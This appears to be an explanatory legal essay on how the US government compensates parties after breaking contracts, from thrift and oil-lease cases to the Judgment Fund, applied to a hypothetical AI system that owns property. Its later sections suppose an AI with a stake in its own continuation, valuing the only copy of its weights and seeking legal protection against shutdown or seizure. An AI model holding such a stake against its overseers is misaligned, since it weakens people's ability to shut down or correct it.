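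### Why lost profits are hard to win

A thrift could win expectation damages for lost profits if it showed that the government could have foreseen them, that the breach had caused the loss, and that the amount was reasonably certain. In *Globe Savings Bank, FSB v. United States* (2006), the Federal Circuit upheld an award of lost profits in all respects but one. But a thrift's profits depend on interest rates and on its managers' decisions, so most claimants found it easier to prove what they had spent or lost.

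An AI system would have a similar problem. Suppose it gave the federal government a flood-warning network worth $5 million in return for a promise to respect its property and contracts until 2047. In 2031 Congress takes the system's $100 million and bars it from further trade. Restitution might come to just $5 million, the value of the network. Reliance damages might cover the extra cost of renting hardware to finish its existing jobs. Only expectation damages would cover the 16 years of lost trade, but a system with four years of earnings could hardly prove what it would have invented by 2047.

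The system could also claim just compensation for the $100 million under the Takings Clause, but that would not cover future trade either. The drafters could cover some of that trade by writing a formula for lost earnings into the contract. Courts generally enforce an agreed sum if it was a reasonable estimate when the parties signed.

### Oil leases, health insurers and nuclear fuel

Claimants do better when the amount is obvious. In 1981 Mobil and another oil company paid the government $156 million for leases off North Carolina. In 1990 Congress barred officials from approving any exploration there for more than a year. The government argued that the companies had lost nothing, because the state's objections would have stopped them from drilling anyway. In *Mobil Oil v. United States* (2000), the Supreme Court ruled eight to one that the government had to return the $156 million because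 it had broken an important promise, even if the leases would never have made a profit.

Mobil had paid cash, whereas Glendale had taken on a troubled business. An AI system would therefore be safer paying for the government's promise with money than with a service that a court would have to value.

Health insurers recovered even more without a contract. The Affordable Care Act created new insurance markets and provided that the government "shall pay" part of insurers' losses there from 2014 to 2016. Congress then barred the health department from using its main funds for the payments, which left insurers more than $12 billion short. In *Maine Community Health Options v. United States* (2020), the Supreme Court held, again by eight to one, that the government still owed the money because Congress had restricted the funds without cancelling the debt.

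The government's fund for paying judgments spent $12.6 billion on contract claims in 2020, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Understanding the Judgment Fund*, and much of that probably went to insurers. They were paid fairly quickly because the Act contained a formula for what each was owed. A federal AI Property Act could include a similar formula, but that formula would protect the system only until Congress clearly repealed it.

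The most expensive broken promise is about nuclear waste. Under a 1982 law, the US government signed contracts with power companies to start collecting their spent fuel by 1998 in return for fees. It has never collected any fuel under those contracts. Cawley (2009) told Congress that the government had paid $565 million in damages and expected to owe more than $12 billion if collection began by 2020. By 2024 it had paid $11.1 billion and expected to owe another $37.6 billion to $44.5 billion, according to an official audit described in Morgan Lewis' *US Spent Fuel Storage Liability Increases While Other Countries Develop Geologic Repositories* (2024).

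Almost 100,000 metric tons of spent fuel remain at the plants (Center on Global Energy Policy, 2026). Courts generally compensate the companies only for storage costs they have already incurred, so the companies must keep suing. Connecticut Yankee asked for a sixth round of damages this spring (Lotshaw, 2026, *Nuclear Co. Seeks More Damages For DOE Disposal Delays*). Money works tolerably well here because a company can buy storage. It would also work for an AI system if the system could rent similar hardware and bill the government.

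### How a claimant gets paid

The government has consented to these suits mainly through the Tucker Act of 1887, which allows claims for money based on the Constitution, a federal statute or regulation, or a contract. Claims above $10,000 normally go to the Court of Federal Claims, which has no juries and can rarely order the government to do anything except pay.

Until 1956, a claimant who won usually had to wait for Congress to appropriate the money, as the Bureau of the Fiscal Service's *About the Judgment Fund* explains. Congress then created the Judgment Fund, a permanent appropriation with no fixed limit. Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Judgment Fund Fact Sheet* (2026) notes that the fund can pay without further action by Congress. The fund paid out about $60 billion between 2008 and 2025, roughly half of it for breach of contract. Congress also gave an open-ended appropriation to the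 separate fund that paid the thrifts.

An AI system's lawyers would need to make sure the agreement explicitly promises interest. In a contract case, the Court of Federal Claims can award interest for the years before judgment only if the contract or a statute provides for it, whereas just compensation for a taking includes interest. On $100 million over ten years, at 4 percent compounded annually, the interest would be $48 million.

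Congress can still block payment. It could withdraw its consent to be sued, as Brandeis warned in *Lynch*, or allow lawsuits but refuse to pay the judgments. After the Civil War, it barred payment of certain claims by anyone who had supported the rebellion. The Supreme Court upheld the ban, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congress’s Authority to Restrict Monetary Civil Settlements*. A later Congress could try a similar ban on payments to AI systems. A claim for just compensation might be harder to block because the Constitution requires payment, but courts have not settled how far Congress can restrict such payments.

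A reform unrelated to AI could also weaken the system's position. CREW, a watchdog group worried about political settlements, suggests several limits on the fund in *It’s time for Congress to check the Judgment Fund’s pockets*. One option would again require a separate appropriation for every judgment, so an AI system that won in court would also need Congress to approve the payment.

### The cancelled grants of 2025

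The Trump administration cancelled thousands of federal grants in 2025, and many recipients asked ordinary federal courts to restore them. That April, the Supreme Court voted five to four in *Department of Education v. California* to pause an order that had kept about $65 million in teacher-training grants in place. The majority thought the states that sued were probably trying to enforce a contract to pay money, so their claim would belong in the Court of Federal Claims.

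In August the Court applied the same reasoning to about $783 million in medical research grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Justice Amy Coney Barrett, whose vote decided the case, thought an ordinary court could still review the general policy behind the cancellations. A recipient might therefore need one lawsuit to challenge the policy and another to get its money. Both rulings were interim orders, but they sent claimants towards a court that could not quickly restore their funding, and a laboratory that wins damages in five years may already have dismissed its staff.

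In January 2026, a federal appeals court in Boston ruled that universities could challenge NIH's 15 percent cap on overhead payments in federal district court because they were contesting a policy rather than claiming a payment. It also upheld the decision against the cap. Grant recipients who sue in the Court of Federal Claims face another obstacle, because the government has argued in some cases that a grant is not a contract covered by the Tucker Act. An AI system that had supplied a flood-warning network would have a good answer to that argument, since the government had received something in return.

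A signed contract could make it harder for an AI system to keep its hardware. If a federal agency seized the machines in breach of the contract, an ordinary court might treat the case as a contract dispute and send it to the Court of Federal Claims, which could award only money.

### The price of breaking a promise

In a hypothetical case, a government seizes $100 million from an AI system. It has a 50 percent chance of losing in court, and if it loses, it will pay 40 percent of the value after ten years. The expected payment is 0.5 × 0.4 × $100 million, or $20 million. If the government can earn 4 percent a year on its money, it needs to set aside only about $13.5 million at the time of the seizure to cover that.

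The government therefore expects to gain $80 million before discounting and $86.5 million after. The table shows how better contract terms and a stronger case would change the price.

| Chance of losing | Payment after ten years | Expected payment | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% of the value | $20 million | $13.5 million |
| 50% | Full value, no interest | $50 million | $33.8 million |
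| 50% | Full value with 4% interest | $74 million | $50 million |
| 90% | Full value with 4% interest | $133 million | $90 million |

Even in the last row, the government gains $10 million before legal costs. If it were certain to lose in court, it would break even. Courts do not normally punish a breach of contract, so compensation for the seized assets alone cannot make the government lose money on the seizure. The Federal Circuit said in Glendale's case that a party to a contract can choose between performing and paying the consequences.

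The price of breaking the promise looks even lower to the politicians who decide. Most will have left office in ten years, and a payment from the Judgment Fund usually comes out of general government money, not the responsible agency's budget. The main deterrent would have to be something the government loses sooner, such as trade with other AI systems.

### When an AI system cannot use the money

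Money is a good substitute for the system's $60 million in bonds, which are promises to pay money. The $40 million of hardware is harder to replace with money, especially if the system was running on it.

If the seizure shuts the system down, someone else may end up with its claim, as happened with some of the thrifts. Benjamin Franklin, a thrift in the Pacific Northwest, had made a profit for 16 straight quarters before Congress changed the rules and regulators seized it, according to Columbia Gorge News. In another case, Murphy reports, a court ruled in 1998 that the FDIC could pursue a failed thrift's claim as its successor, while the private investors could seek only the return of their investment. A federal agency therefore owned the right to sue the government for breaking its contract. A federal receiver that took over an AI system's affairs could acquire the system's claim in the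 same way.

The six-year deadline for suing could also bar a claim. If the government switched a system off in 2031 and restarted it in 2046, its claim would be nine years late. The law allows extra time to people under a legal disability, such as children, but no court has decided whether this exception covers a suspended program.

If the 2031 Act had abolished AI property, a system that is still running would need a human or a company to hold the award. Even if the system could own the money, it might no longer be enough to buy what the system needs. Courts usually value property at the date the government took it. If the price of computing hardware quadrupled during the case, $40 million would replace only a quarter of what the system had lost. A safety law might also forbid AI systems from buying advanced chips.

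The Sioux have refused a court award for the Black Hills because money could not replace the land. The Fort Laramie treaty of 1868 promised them the Black Hills, and Congress took the land in 1877 after gold miners moved in. The Sioux could not bring their claim to court until Congress passed a special law in 1920. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of $17.1 million, the land's value in 1877, plus 5 percent simple interest, for a total of about $105 million. Interest compounded annually at the same rate would have brought the total to about $2.6 billion.

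The Sioux did not take the money, because the Black Hills are sacred to them and many feared that accepting payment would end their claim to the land. In 1985 Senator Bill Bradley introduced a bill to return about 1.3 million acres, but it failed. The award stayed in government accounts, where it had grown to more than $1 billion by 2011.

An AI system might also value something above its market price, such as the only complete copy of its own weights. A system that lost that copy could not refuse the money and press its claim for generations, as the Sioux can. The drafters of an AI Property Act could require an independent archive to keep a backup and promise replacement computing power instead of cash. If the government broke that promise too, the Court of Federal Claims could probably award only what the computing power would have cost.
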